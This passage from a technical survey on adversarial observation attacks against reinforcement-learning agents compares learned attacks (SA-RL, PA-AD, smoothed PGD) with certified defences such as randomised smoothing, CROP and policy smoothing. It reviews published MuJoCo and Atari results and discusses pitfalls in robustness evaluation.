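- The adversary's action is the false observation ŝ, which it picks from B(s).
- The victim then draws an action from π(a|ŝ) and the environment responds, so the next state has probability Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a).
- The adversary's reward is minus the victim's reward.

Zhang and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2020. A Markov decision process has an optimal policy under mild conditions, so the equivalence means that a strongest adversary exists and that reinforcement learning can search for it. The result assumes that the victim has no memory. When the victim remembers past observations, Zhang and Chen give the adversary a memory too.

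A two-step example shows how planning helps the adversary. If the victim sees the true state, it earns 1 and walks on to solid ground, where it earns 1 again whatever it observes. If it sees a false observation, it earns 2 and steps on to a ledge, where a second false observation makes it fall and earn −10. With γ = 0.9, the adversary's return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 if it shows the true state first, and −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 if it falsifies both observations. An attack that only lowers the immediate reward would show the true state first. Robust Sarsa would do the same if the victim can normally walk along the ledge safely, because the attack's Q-function assumes normal play after the first bad action.

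Zhang and Chen also attack an agent that has no neural network, only a table with one action per cell of a grid. The agent has to reach a target worth 1 and avoid traps worth −1. The adversary may show it any of the four neighbouring cells in place of its own. The agent reaches the target when it isn't attacked, but the best adversary makes it walk into a trap again and again. A table has no gradients, so gradient masking can't play any part here. The weakness is in the policy itself, and a policy with a small memory of past observations almost removed it.

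### Training the adversary

For a robot, the adversary is a neural network that takes the true state and outputs a distribution over perturbations Δ. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a perturbation Δ from the adversary's network.
2. Clip s + Δ so that it lies in B(s), and show the result to the victim.
3. Let the victim act. Record s, Δ, the next state and the victim's reward with its sign reversed.
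4. After a batch of steps, update the adversary with PPO. Perturbations become more likely if the victim earned less than expected after them.
5. Repeat until training ends, then measure the victim's average reward under the finished adversary.

Zhang and Chen call this the "optimal" attack, with quotation marks because a network trained with PPO may not reach the optimum. Later papers mostly call it SA-RL.

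PPO computes gradients only through the adversary's own network, so flat or misleading gradients in the victim do not stop it. For example, the sigmoid policy in the worked example of masking had a computed derivative of exactly zero. If the adversary's first perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of them still exceed 0.5 and make the wrong action more likely than the right one. The victim's reward then falls, and the adversary learns from that.

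SA-RL can still miss a weakness if its random perturbations never trigger it. In the version of that example with 1,000 averaged sensors, independent perturbations mostly cancel, so the victim's reward would never fall and PPO would have nothing to learn from.

The attack also requires extensive access to the victim. For each victim, Zhang and Chen trained between 100 and 200 adversaries with different learning rates and other settings, and reported the one that left the lowest reward. Suppose each adversary needs 2 million steps, as many as their Hopper agents took to train. A robot that acts 100 times a second would have to run for 5.6 hours per adversary, or 23 days for 100 of them. Throughout, the attacker would have to read the true state, alter the sensor signals and measure the reward, and the robot would fall repeatedly. A developer can do all of this easily in a simulator. SA-RL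 is therefore a strong audit, but an attacker is unlikely to train it on a deployed machine.

### The results for SA-PPO

The table compares the agents' reward under SA-RL with their lowest reward under Zhang and Chen's five other attacks, again averaged over 50 episodes.

| Agent | No attack | Lowest of the five | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3167 | 794 | 636 ± 9 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3705 | 1130 | 1076 ± 791 |
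| Walker2d, PPO | 4472 | 1336 | 1086 ± 516 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4487 | 3668 | 2908 ± 1136 |
| Ant, PPO | 5687 | 268 | −872 ± 436 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 ± 1117 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7117 | 489 | −660 ± 219 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3632 | 3283 | 3028 ± 23 |

SA-RL reduced the SA-PPO agents' reward by 71% on Hopper, 41% on Ant, 35% on Walker2d and 17% on HalfCheetah. Three of the earlier attacks had instead raised the SA-PPO agent's reward on Ant. The undefended Ant and HalfCheetah agents got negative rewards because the adversary made them move backwards, whereas Robust Sarsa had only made them stop.

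Some of the extra damage may be due to chance. On Hopper, SA-RL beat Robust Sarsa by 54 points, about half a standard error. On Ant, the gap was 901 points, or about three standard errors, but the lowest of many noisy averages tends to lie below the true value. If 100 adversaries were all equally strong, chance would put the lowest average on Ant about 400 points too low. Rerunning the winning adversary on new episodes removes this bias.

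The adversary clips its perturbations to the same B(s) as the other attacks, so a larger budget does not explain the damage. Gradient masking or the objective might explain it, because SA-RL, unlike Robust Sarsa, ignores the victim's gradients and plans ahead. Zhang and Chen favour the objective as the explanation. On Hopper, they raised the weight κ of the SA penalty as far as 1.0, where the reward without an attack fell to 1,436, but the agents never matched the lowest reward of agents trained with ATLA. They conclude that making the network less sensitive is not always enough. Loose bounds during training could also have limited the SA-PPO agents.

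Their wider comparison gives the lowest reward under any of the six attacks for seven kinds of agent.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1259 | −513 | −886 |
| Training under the critic attack | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| SA-PPO | 1076 | 2908 | 2511 | 3028 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2213 | 33 | 2170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1224 | 3219 | 716 | 2485 |
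| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 1772 | 3239 | 3765 | 4806 |

Agents trained under the critic attack did worse than undefended agents on Hopper and Walker2d. Testing with Robust Sarsa alone would have hidden this on Hopper, where the agent trained under the critic attack scored 1,219 and plain PPO scored 794. Under the SA-RL attack, they scored 291 and 636 respectively. On Ant, whose observation has 111 coordinates, ATLA offered little protection without the SA penalty. ATLA with the penalty scored highest on all four robots.

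### PA-AD

SA-RL has to learn a perturbation for every coordinate of the observation, which means 11 numbers for Hopper but thousands for an Atari frame. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a false observation does harm only by changing the agent's action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so choosing how to change the action is a much smaller problem than choosing how to change the picture.

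The PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director) attack has two parts, a director and an actor. The director is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At each step it chooses a direction in which to push the victim's behaviour, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. The actor, which is not trained, uses the victim's parameters to search B(s) for an observation that pushes the behaviour as far as possible in that direction.

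Sun and colleagues prove that dividing the adversary into a director and an actor does not, in principle, rule out the strongest attack. At least one strongest adversary always pushes the policy as far as B(s) allows in some direction, so a director that tries every direction will find it. The proof assumes that the actor can push the policy that far.

In practice the actor takes a gradient step. For a victim with continuous actions, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write its task as

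ŝ = the observation in B(s) that minimises ‖π(ŝ) − â‖²,

where â is the action the director asks for. At the true observation, the direction of steepest descent is Jᵀ(â − π(s)), up to a constant factor, where J holds the derivatives of the victim's action with respect to each coordinate. The FGSM step follows the sign of this vector.

Masking would interfere with PA-AD through J. If J is zero, the actor returns the true observation regardless of the director's output. The victim then earns the same reward for every output, so the director cannot learn and the agent appears perfectly robust under PA-AD.

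Misleading derivatives would do less harm, because the director learns from outcomes. If choosing a step to the left happens to make the robot fall over backwards, the director will keep choosing it. But its choices are still limited. Hopper has 11 coordinates and three joints, so B(s) has 2,048 corners, and a single FGSM step can reach at most 112 of them. The victim's derivatives determine which ones. SA-RL can learn to show the victim any point in B(s).

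SA-RL and PA-AD both plan ahead and can use the same budget, but only PA-AD depends on the victim's gradients, so comparing them can help detect gradient masking. If SA-RL does far more damage to a defended agent, masking is a plausible reason. If PA-AD does more, the gradients evidently led to damaging observations. The comparison is not conclusive, since either adversary may have trained badly.

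### SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR in later evaluations

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran both attacks on all three defences. They trained 17 agents per method with the official code and reported the median performance over 50 episodes at the usual budgets.

| Agent | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
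|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3081 | 1763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3518 | 3045 | 1407 | 1476 | 1286 |
| Hopper, RADIAL | 3254 | 2558 | 1307 | 993 | 1696 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 3629 | 3150 | 1171 | 1452 | 2124 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4662 | 4507 | 1062 | 719 | 336 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4875 | 4833 | 2775 | 3356 | 997 |
| Walker2d, RADIAL | 2531 | 2316 | 1239 | 426 | 1353 |
| Walker2d, WocaR | 4226 | 4373 | 3358 | 2385 | 1064 |
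| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5048 | 918 | 1049 | −213 | −69 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 4780 | 3759 | 2727 | 1443 | 1551 |
| HalfCheetah, RADIAL | 4739 | 2961 | 1327 | 1522 | 1968 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 4723 | 4543 | 3302 | 2270 | 2498 |
| Ant, PPO | 5381 | 1768 | 1097 | −1398 | −3107 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 5367 | 5114 | 4396 | 4227 | 2355 |
| Ant, RADIAL | 4358 | 4205 | 3742 | 2364 | 3261 |
| Ant, WocaR | 4069 | 3689 | 3176 | 1868 | 1830 |

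MAD makes the defended agents look much more robust than they are. On Hopper, it reduced the WocaR agent's reward by 13%, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by 68%. The twelve defended agents lost between 46% and 83% of their reward under the most damaging attack on each. The defences do help, since every defended agent still kept more reward than plain PPO on the same robot, although RADIAL's lead on Walker2d was only 90 points.

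For SA-PPO, PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL on three of the four robots, and the difference on Walker2d was very large. These agents' gradients were good enough for PA-AD to find observations that SA-RL had missed, which is evidence against strong masking. However, Li and colleagues give only one row per robot for SA-PPO and do not separate agents trained with gradient steps from those trained with bounds.

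In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) test the gradient-trained version, which is most at risk of masking. They trained 15 agents per method and report the median performance, normalised and averaged over Walker and Hopper.

| Agent | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.870 | 0.595 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| SA-PPO (SGLD) | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.384 | 0.418 | 0.266 |
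| RADIAL | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.284 | 0.133 | 0.169 |
| WocaR | 0.895 | 0.788 | 0.342 | 0.438 | 0.383 |

SA-RL was a weaker attack than PA-AD, scoring 0.418 against 0.266 (lower is stronger). It should have been the stronger one if SGLD training had made gradient steps ineffective against these policies. The scores average only two robots, so they are weak evidence against strong masking in the SGLD version of SA-PPO.

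RADIAL shows the opposite pattern. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on all four robots in the evaluation by Li and colleagues, though the gap on HalfCheetah was just under two standard errors. SA-RL also did more damage in the averages from Sun, Gao and Weng. Masking would produce this pattern, but there are two reasons to doubt that explanation. Undefended PPO has a larger gap on Hopper than RADIAL does (744 points versus 703), and RADIAL trains on bounds, so its training includes no gradient search that the policy could learn to defeat.

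A much larger search makes masking look even less likely. Andam and colleagues attacked each agent with 432 Robust Sarsa adversaries, 600 SA-RL adversaries and 1,296 PA-AD adversaries. Their RADIAL agents scored about the same under SA-RL and PA-AD, with 4,037 and 4,033 on HalfCheetah, 888 and 937 on Hopper, and 792 and 824 on Walker2d. Poor settings for PA-AD may therefore explain the earlier gap between the two attacks, although these were different agents.

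The two evaluations disagree badly about which defence is best. The next table gives the lowest reward under any attack.

| Robot | Evaluation | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Li and colleagues | 1286 | 993 | 1171 |
| Hopper | Andam and colleagues | 1129 | 859 | 596 |
| Walker2d | Li and colleagues | 997 | 426 | 1064 |
| Walker2d | Andam and colleagues | 401 | 543 | 185 |
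| HalfCheetah | Li and colleagues | 1443 | 1327 | 2270 |
| HalfCheetah | Andam and colleagues | 3796 | 4028 | −89 |

(The figures from Andam and colleagues match those in their other 2026 paper, which compared the three penalties, so the two papers do not confirm each other.)

On HalfCheetah the order is completely reversed. One RADIAL agent lost less than 1% of its reward to 2,328 adversaries, and the other lost 72% to far fewer. Several differences could contribute:

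- **The training loss.** Andam and colleagues wrote their own versions of the defences. They report that the official RADIAL code takes the worst of six terms where the published loss has two, and that the official WocaR code leaves out the weights for important states. Their own WocaR agents train without any stability penalty.
- **The choice of agent.** Li and colleagues report the median of 17 agents. Andam and colleagues tried many training settings and kept the one that did best under attack.
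- **The average.** Li and colleagues average over all episodes. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of episodes. If a robot earns 5,000 in a quarter of its episodes and 400 in the rest, the ordinary mean is 1,550 and the interquartile mean is 400. The SA-PPO figure for Walker2d, 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097, could hide a spread like this.

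Andam and colleagues also found a bug in the official SA-PPO code, which later projects copied. It makes the SGLD noise far too small early in training, when the budget is still growing. The search then stays close to the true observation, where the gradient is zero. They also report that another method, power iteration, found a larger shift in the action in one step than SGLD found in ten. Agents trained with the official SGLD code have therefore faced a weaker attack than the published method describes.

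### When learned adversaries fail

SA-RL is sometimes the weakest of the serious attacks. Sun, Gao and Weng trained a smoothed PPO agent against a learned adversary, and its normalised reward was 0.989 without an attack. SA-RL lowered this only to 0.844, but PA-AD lowered it to 0.553 and Robust Sarsa to 0.449, so testing with SA-RL alone would have made the agent look much more robust than it was.

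The Walker2d agent that Andam and colleagues trained with PA-ATLA is a still clearer example. It earned a reward of 5,781 without an attack. The best of 600 SA-RL adversaries reduced its reward to 4,701, and the best of 1,296 PA-AD adversaries reduced it to 3,737. Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan for later attacks, reduced it to 1,624.

Both agents had trained against learned adversaries and may have learned to resist that kind of attacker. Zhang and Chen's results weakly support this explanation. Robust Sarsa did more damage than SA-RL to five of their 28 agents, and four of those five had trained with ATLA, but only one of the five gaps exceeds two standard errors.

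Bad settings are a more ordinary reason for an attack to fail. Andam and colleagues ran 432 settings of PA-AD against six defences and picked out the most damaging 5% for each, and the resulting lists had little in common. An evaluator who tunes PA-AD on plain PPO and reuses the settings on a defended agent may therefore overrate the defence. Part of the mismatch could be noise, because training is erratic enough that two runs against the same defence might also produce different lists. Comparing lists from repeated runs would show how much of the mismatch is noise.

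A short search is risky for the same reason. When Andam and colleagues tried Robust Sarsa with 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly chosen settings, no trial beat the full grid of 432, although the larger samples came closer. Testing six methods thoroughly took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot.

### Why the lowest reward is the one to report

Each attack gives only an upper estimate of the worst case W, so the lowest result across attacks is the most informative. In the evaluation by Li and colleagues, the most damaging attack was SA-RL for seven of the sixteen agents in the table above, PA-AD for another seven, and Robust Sarsa for two, so no single attack found the lowest result for every agent.

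An average over attacks depends on how many weak ones the evaluator includes. Zhang and Chen's SA-PPO agent for Ant had an average reward of 4,076 across the six attacks, 5% below its reward without an attack, but the strongest attack reduced its reward to 2,511. Adding ten more kinds of random noise would raise the average without changing the minimum.

Andam and colleagues also suggest averaging over the most damaging few percent of adversaries, for uses where a rare failure is tolerable. The percentage can change how training methods rank. On Walker2d, their own method, Advis, beat SA-PPO when they averaged over the worst 2% of adversaries or fewer, and lost when they included more.

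The lowest reward across attacks has to be taken separately for each agent and task. Sun, Gao and Weng instead average each attack's rewards over two robots and then take the lowest average, which can hide a failure. Suppose attack A leaves a reward of 0.2 on Walker and 0.8 on Hopper, and attack B does the reverse. Both averages are 0.5, but the worst-case reward on each robot is at most 0.2.

Percentage losses can also mislead, because an agent that loses a smaller share of its reward under attack can still end up with less. Li and colleagues trained an Ant agent only against the strongest adversary they could learn, and its reward fell by just 4% under attack, from 1,709 to 1,648. Their SA-PPO agent lost 56% but still earned more, at 2,355.

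Evaluations should report the number of adversaries alongside the minimum, because trying more adversaries can lower the minimum but can't raise it. A defence tested against 30 adversaries has an unfair advantage over one tested against 2,000.

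## What certificates guarantee, and how smoothed agents were overrated

An evaluator who keeps adding adversaries can keep finding lower rewards and has no way to know when to stop. A certificate avoids this search because it is a proof about every observation in the perturbation set, however an attacker produces it. If the proof is correct, no transfer attack or learned adversary that stays inside the set can violate the guarantee.

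An attack can seem to break a certificate because the attacker used a larger budget than the certificate allows, or measured it in a different norm. The attack may also have lowered a quantity that the certificate does not cover, such as the reward when the proof concerns single actions. If neither is the case, there is an error in the proof, the code or an assumption. For example, the theorem behind SA-PPO had the wrong constant for years.

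### Certified actions and the reward

The bounds that SA-DQN and RADIAL use in training can also certify actions. The action certification rate is the share of frames where the bounds prove that no observation in B(s) changes the agent's action.

A certification rate of 100% guarantees the score in a deterministic game, but a rate of 99% may guarantee very little. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it leaves ten steps at which the action might change. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that one changed action early on can send the agent down an entirely different path. The rate was calculated on frames from the original path, so it doesn't cover the new one.

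The table gives their results for ε = 1/255. They propose the greedy worst case to estimate the reward under the worst attack.

| Agent | Game | No attack | PGD | Greedy worst case | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| RADIAL-DQN | Freeway | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
| A3C | Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| RADIAL-A3C | Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 75.5% |
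| RADIAL-DQN | Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| RADIAL-DQN, upper-bound loss | Pong | 9.9 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 95.0% |
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

The certification rate can have little to do with reward, as the two RADIAL-DQN agents for Pong show. The agent trained on the upper-bound loss has the higher rate, but it plays worse without an attack and its greedy worst-case reward is only 2.5. The other agent has more uncertified frames, where its action might change, yet it still wins every point when the worst of those changes happen. In most of those frames, the choice of action probably hardly matters, such as when the ball is moving away.

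### Is the greedy worst-case reward a bound?

The measure works as follows:

1. At each step, compute the lower and upper bounds on every action's Q-value over B(s).
2. List the actions an attacker might be able to induce. An action is on the list if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
3. Make the agent take the action on the list with the lowest Q-value at the true state.
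4. Repeat to the end of the episode and add up the rewards.

For an A3C agent, action probabilities take the place of Q-values. The whole procedure needs only one pass through the episode.

The full version of this calculation tries every listed action at every step and keeps the lowest total. Oikarinen and colleagues call the result the absolute worst-case reward. It is a true lower bound if the policy and the environment are deterministic, because the list contains every action an attacker can induce. But two possible actions at each of 80 steps give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, sequences to try.

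The greedy version follows only one of these sequences, so it can overestimate the worst-case reward. Suppose an attacker can make the agent go left, with a Q-value of 3, or right, with a Q-value of 5. These Q-values are for play with no further attack. If the attack continues, going left still earns 3, but going right ends in a crash worth −10. The greedy version follows the left branch because its Q-value is lower, and it returns 3 even though the attacker can cause the crash.

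The greedy worst-case reward can also be lower than W, the expected return under the strongest adversary. This can happen when the bounds are loose, because the list may then include an action that no attacker can induce, and the calculation may use it. The greedy worst-case reward is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on W.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy and absolute measures on the first 80 steps of Freeway, where the result depended on whether the agent earned its first point. The two measures matched in every episode at three of five budgets. At the other two, the greedy measure was too high in 3 of 40 episodes. This agreement is good, but the test covered only a short stretch of one simple game with a single RADIAL agent. A longer game offers more chances for a greedy choice to go wrong.

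The measure is most useful when it stays high, as it does for RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner. A low value is harder to interpret. SA-DQN scores 44,300 on RoadRunner under PGD, but its greedy worst case is 0. Either PGD missed damaging observations, or the bounds allowed actions that no attacker could induce. The result for the ordinary A3C agent on Pong is similarly ambiguous, with a perfect score under PGD but a greedy score of −21. The bounds certify none of its actions, as expected for a network that was not trained to keep them tight, so the low score does not show whether PGD failed.

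### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies actions without computing bounds through the network. Before acting, the agent makes many copies of its observation and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. The network outputs an action for each copy, and the agent takes the most common one.

Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy leads to the most popular action, and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. Sun, Gao and Weng prove that the smoothed action cannot change if the attacker's perturbation has an ℓ2 length below

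R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The certified radius R exists because shifting the observation also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. A shift of length d can change Φ⁻¹ of any action's probability by at most d/σ, whatever the network does.

For σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the gap is 2.56. An attacker can lower the first and raise the second by at most 10 each per unit of distance, which closes the gap by at most 20 per unit. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length at least 2.56/20, or 0.128. Gradient masking cannot affect this argument because it doesn't use the network's gradients.

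This radius is much smaller than the attack budgets used in Atari tests. On a single frame of 84 × 84 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change every pixel by 0.05, which gives an ℓ2 length of 0.05 × 84 = 4.2. That is 33 times the radius, so the certificate gives no guarantee for such an attack. Even changing each pixel by 1/255 gives a length of 0.33, which also exceeds the radius.

The usable radius is smaller still, because the computer has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from samples. Sun, Gao and Weng use 100 noisy copies. To allow for sampling error, they subtract 0.122 from the estimate of p₁ and add 0.122 to the estimate of p₂. At σ = 0.1, a split of 90 votes to 10 then certifies a radius of only 0.076. If all 100 copies agree, the radius is 0.116, the most this procedure can certify. With 10,000 copies, the maximum would rise to about 0.22, still far below 4.2.

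Sampling also makes the guarantee statistical. Each of the two estimates has up to a 5% chance of being wrong by more than its margin, though the real error rate is probably much lower because the inequality used to compute the margin is conservative. The certificate applies to the action that would win with infinitely many copies, so an agent that counts 100 votes can occasionally choose a different action when the vote is close.

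For robots, no such radius exists, because even a small perturbation can slightly change a continuous action. Sun, Gao and Weng instead smooth each part of the action by taking its median over noisy copies, and bound how far an attacker can move that median. If the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most ε, the attacked median stays between two percentiles of the unattacked actions,

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

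Hopper's observation has only 11 coordinates, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.25. With a σ of 0.2, the median action must stay between about the 11th and 89th percentiles. Unlike the radius on Atari, this guarantee covers the budget that attackers use. But it limits only the action, and the range between those percentiles may include actions that make the robot fall.

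### CROP's certificates

*CROP* certifies single actions by averaging the Q-values over noisy copies instead of counting votes. The formula for the radius requires a fixed range. Vote shares are always between 0 and 1, but Q-values have no such range, so *CROP* estimates the lowest and highest Q-values from a large set of states.

Sun, Gao and Weng object that the true range may be wider than the estimate, which would make the certified radius too large. In their example, the top two actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3. With σ = 0.1 and 100 samples, a range of −3.5 to 3.5 gives a radius of 0.086, but a range of −10 to 10 gives only 0.007.

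*CROP* clips every Q-value to the estimated range before averaging. If the agent also acts on the clipped values, they cannot leave that range, and the proof holds. A poor estimate of the range may make the agent play worse, but it does not invalidate the certificate. The objection still applies to anyone who computes the radius with clipping and then runs the agent on its original Q-values.

*CROP* also gives three lower bounds on the return over H steps against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε at every step. The perturbations over the whole episode have a combined ℓ2 norm of at most ε√H.

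The first bound concerns the expected return of an agent that adds fresh noise to each observation. It subtracts

0.8 × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × ε√H/σ

from the expected return without an attack. For ε = 0.01, H = 100 and σ = 0.1, the attacker could cost the agent 80% of the entire possible range, so the bound is nearly useless even at this small budget.

The second bound uses percentiles. For the same numbers, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without an attack, because Φ(−1) is about 0.16. This guarantee can be useful if the agent rarely plays badly when it faces only noise.

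The third bound comes from a tree search. At each state, *CROP* computes a radius for every alternative action, and these radii determine which actions the attacker could induce with a given ε. The search follows all of them and records the lowest return. It then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and searches again. Like the absolute worst-case reward, this bound requires a deterministic environment. The number of branches can also grow very quickly.

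In tests on nine training methods, RADIAL had the largest certified radii in Freeway at every noise level, and SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation had the largest in Pong. For the more robust agents in Freeway, the tree-search lower bound on the return equalled the score under PGD over a wide range of budgets. When the two are equal, that score is the exact worst case, so no stronger attack can lower it. In other cases, agents had the same score under PGD but very different certificates.

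### Policy smoothing and attackers who adapt

*CROP*'s proofs for its first two bounds treat the perturbations as one fixed sequence, but a real attacker can react. After seeing the agent's first action, the attacker may be able to infer something about the noise the agent added and choose the next perturbation accordingly. The perturbed observations then no longer follow the shifted Gaussian distribution that earlier proofs relied on.

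*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves a bound that holds against an attacker who has a single ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode and can save it for the moments that matter most. The agent adds one draw of Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result, without voting over several draws.

The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by choosing perturbations at random. It then shows that, in the worst possible game, the attacker can do no better than spend all of B on one coordinate of the first observation. The problem reduces to shifting a single Gaussian variable, and the result is

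P(reward reaches a target under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where p is the probability of reaching the target without an attack. If the agent wins 95% of its games with σ = 0.2, an attacker with B = 0.2 cannot bring its win rate below 74%. With B = 0.4, the guarantee falls to 36%. Applying the bound to every possible target gives a lower bound on the expected reward.

With B = ε√H, this theorem gives the same formula as *CROP*'s percentile bound. That bound therefore also holds against an adaptive attacker, as long as the agent draws fresh noise at each step.

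| Certificate | What cannot change or fall too far | Attacker's ℓ2 budget | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting radius | One action | Per observation | Enough noisy copies |
| *CROP*, radius | One action | Per observation | Q-values clipped to a known range |
| *CROP*, expectation and percentile | Expected or percentile return | Per step | Fresh noise at every step |
| *CROP*, tree search | Lowest return | Per step | Deterministic environment |
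| Policy smoothing | Chance of reaching a reward, expected reward | Whole episode | Fresh noise at every step |

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and on shortened versions of Pong and Freeway. In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent obtained under attack. This comparison favours the defence even if the attack was weak, because a stronger attack could lower the undefended agent's reward but not the smoothed agent's guarantee.

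The guarantee does not carry over to a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 points. The theorem has to cover games in which one perturbation affects every later reward. In Pong, a lost point hardly affects the next one, so the attacker has to use more of the budget to keep winning, but the proof does not account for this.

Long episodes cause the same problem in simulated robot tasks. In Hopper, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 at each step adds up to a total ℓ2 budget B of almost 8 over 1,000 steps. With σ = 0.2, B/σ is about 39, so the bound guarantees practically nothing.

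Kumar and colleagues also attacked their smoothed agents. The attack searches for an observation that makes the agent take an action with a low Q-value, and skips any step where the possible damage is below a threshold. To account for the smoothing, it averages the Q-values over 128 draws of noise. The attack did little damage, and the agents kept far more reward than the certificate guaranteed.

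Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the agents are as robust as this result suggests. The bound may be loose for these games. It is tight in that some game reaches it exactly, but that game has one step and gives its whole reward if a single noisy number stays below a threshold. The attack may also be weak. It changes the action that is best on average, while the agent acts on one draw of noise that the attacker cannot predict. The original attack also stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between two actions, to save budget. If the version for smoothed agents does the same, the noise may easily push an observation back to the safe side.

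### The attack that ignored the noise

Sun, Gao and Weng found that smoothed agents looked much less robust under a better attack. Their own smoothed agent, S-DQN, passes each noisy copy of the observation through a denoiser, a network trained to remove the noise, before an ordinary Q-network votes on the action. *CROP* had tested smoothed agents with ordinary PGD, which computes its gradients on an observation without noise, even though these agents never act on such an observation.

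Their replacement, the Smoothed Attack, can modify any gradient attack. The PGD version, S-PGD, starts from the true observation and repeats three operations:

1. Add a fresh draw of Gaussian noise to the current perturbed observation.
2. Compute the gradient that makes the smoothed agent's preferred action less likely on this noisy copy.
3. Move the perturbed observation along the gradient, without keeping the added noise, and project it back into the budget.

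The table gives the average score over five episodes with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. S-PA-AD makes the same change to PA-AD.

| Attack on S-DQN | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 | – |
| PGD | 19.4 | 32.0 | 17,740 | 23.6% |
| S-PGD | 18.4 | 6.6 | 0 | 61.8% |
| PA-AD | 19.4 | 19.8 | 0 | 48.1% |
| S-PA-AD | 18.6 | 13.0 | 0 | 55.4% |

In Freeway, ordinary PGD made the agent look almost invulnerable, with a loss of 6%. S-PGD took away 81% of its score. In RoadRunner, the agent kept more than a third of its score under PGD and nothing under S-PGD. Five episodes are few, but the standard deviations in Freeway were only about 2 points, compared with a difference of 25 between the two attacks. In Pong, the difference of 1 point could easily be chance. (The averages measure losses in Pong from the lowest possible score of −21.)

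An attacker who ignores the noise can make the agent safer by mistake. Suppose an agent observes one number, whose true value is 0, and has two actions. Its network chooses the wrong action if the number is between −0.03 and −0.02 or above 0.04. With σ = 0.1, the right action gets about 62% of the votes from noisy copies. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 who ignores the noise may move the observation to −0.025, where the network is wrong. But the noise moves nearly all the copies out of that narrow range, and the right action now gets about 70% of the votes.

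An attacker who includes the noise will move the observation to 0.05 instead. There, only about 43% of the copies vote for the right action, so the smoothed agent chooses the wrong one. The certified radius in this example is 0.03, so the attack does not contradict the certificate.

S-PGD did not contradict any certificate for S-DQN either. Its budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 4.2, while the certified radius is at most 0.116. The earlier test overestimated the agent's robustness to attacks beyond that radius, where the only evidence came from attacks.

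PGD and S-PGD have the same budget and both try to make the agent's preferred action less likely, so the difference in their results comes from the gradients. The attacker using PGD had computed the gradients of a different agent, one without noise. The effect resembles the masking that randomness causes, but smoothing did not hide the agent's gradients.

PA-AD was less sensitive to the mistake, perhaps because its director learns from the victim's actual rewards. It reduced the Freeway score to 19.8 even without modelling the noise.

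### Smoothing an agent that never trained with noise

Sun, Gao and Weng also retested the older approach, which adds smoothing to a finished agent without further training. They used the stronger attacks for the smoothed agents. The scores below are averages over the three games, normalised so that an ordinary DQN gets 1 without an attack.

| Base agent | No attack, original | No attack, smoothed | ε = 0.01, original | ε = 0.01, smoothed |
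|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.000 | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN | 0.949 | 0.345 | 0.825 | 0.316 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.926 | 0.310 | 0.947 | 0.295 |
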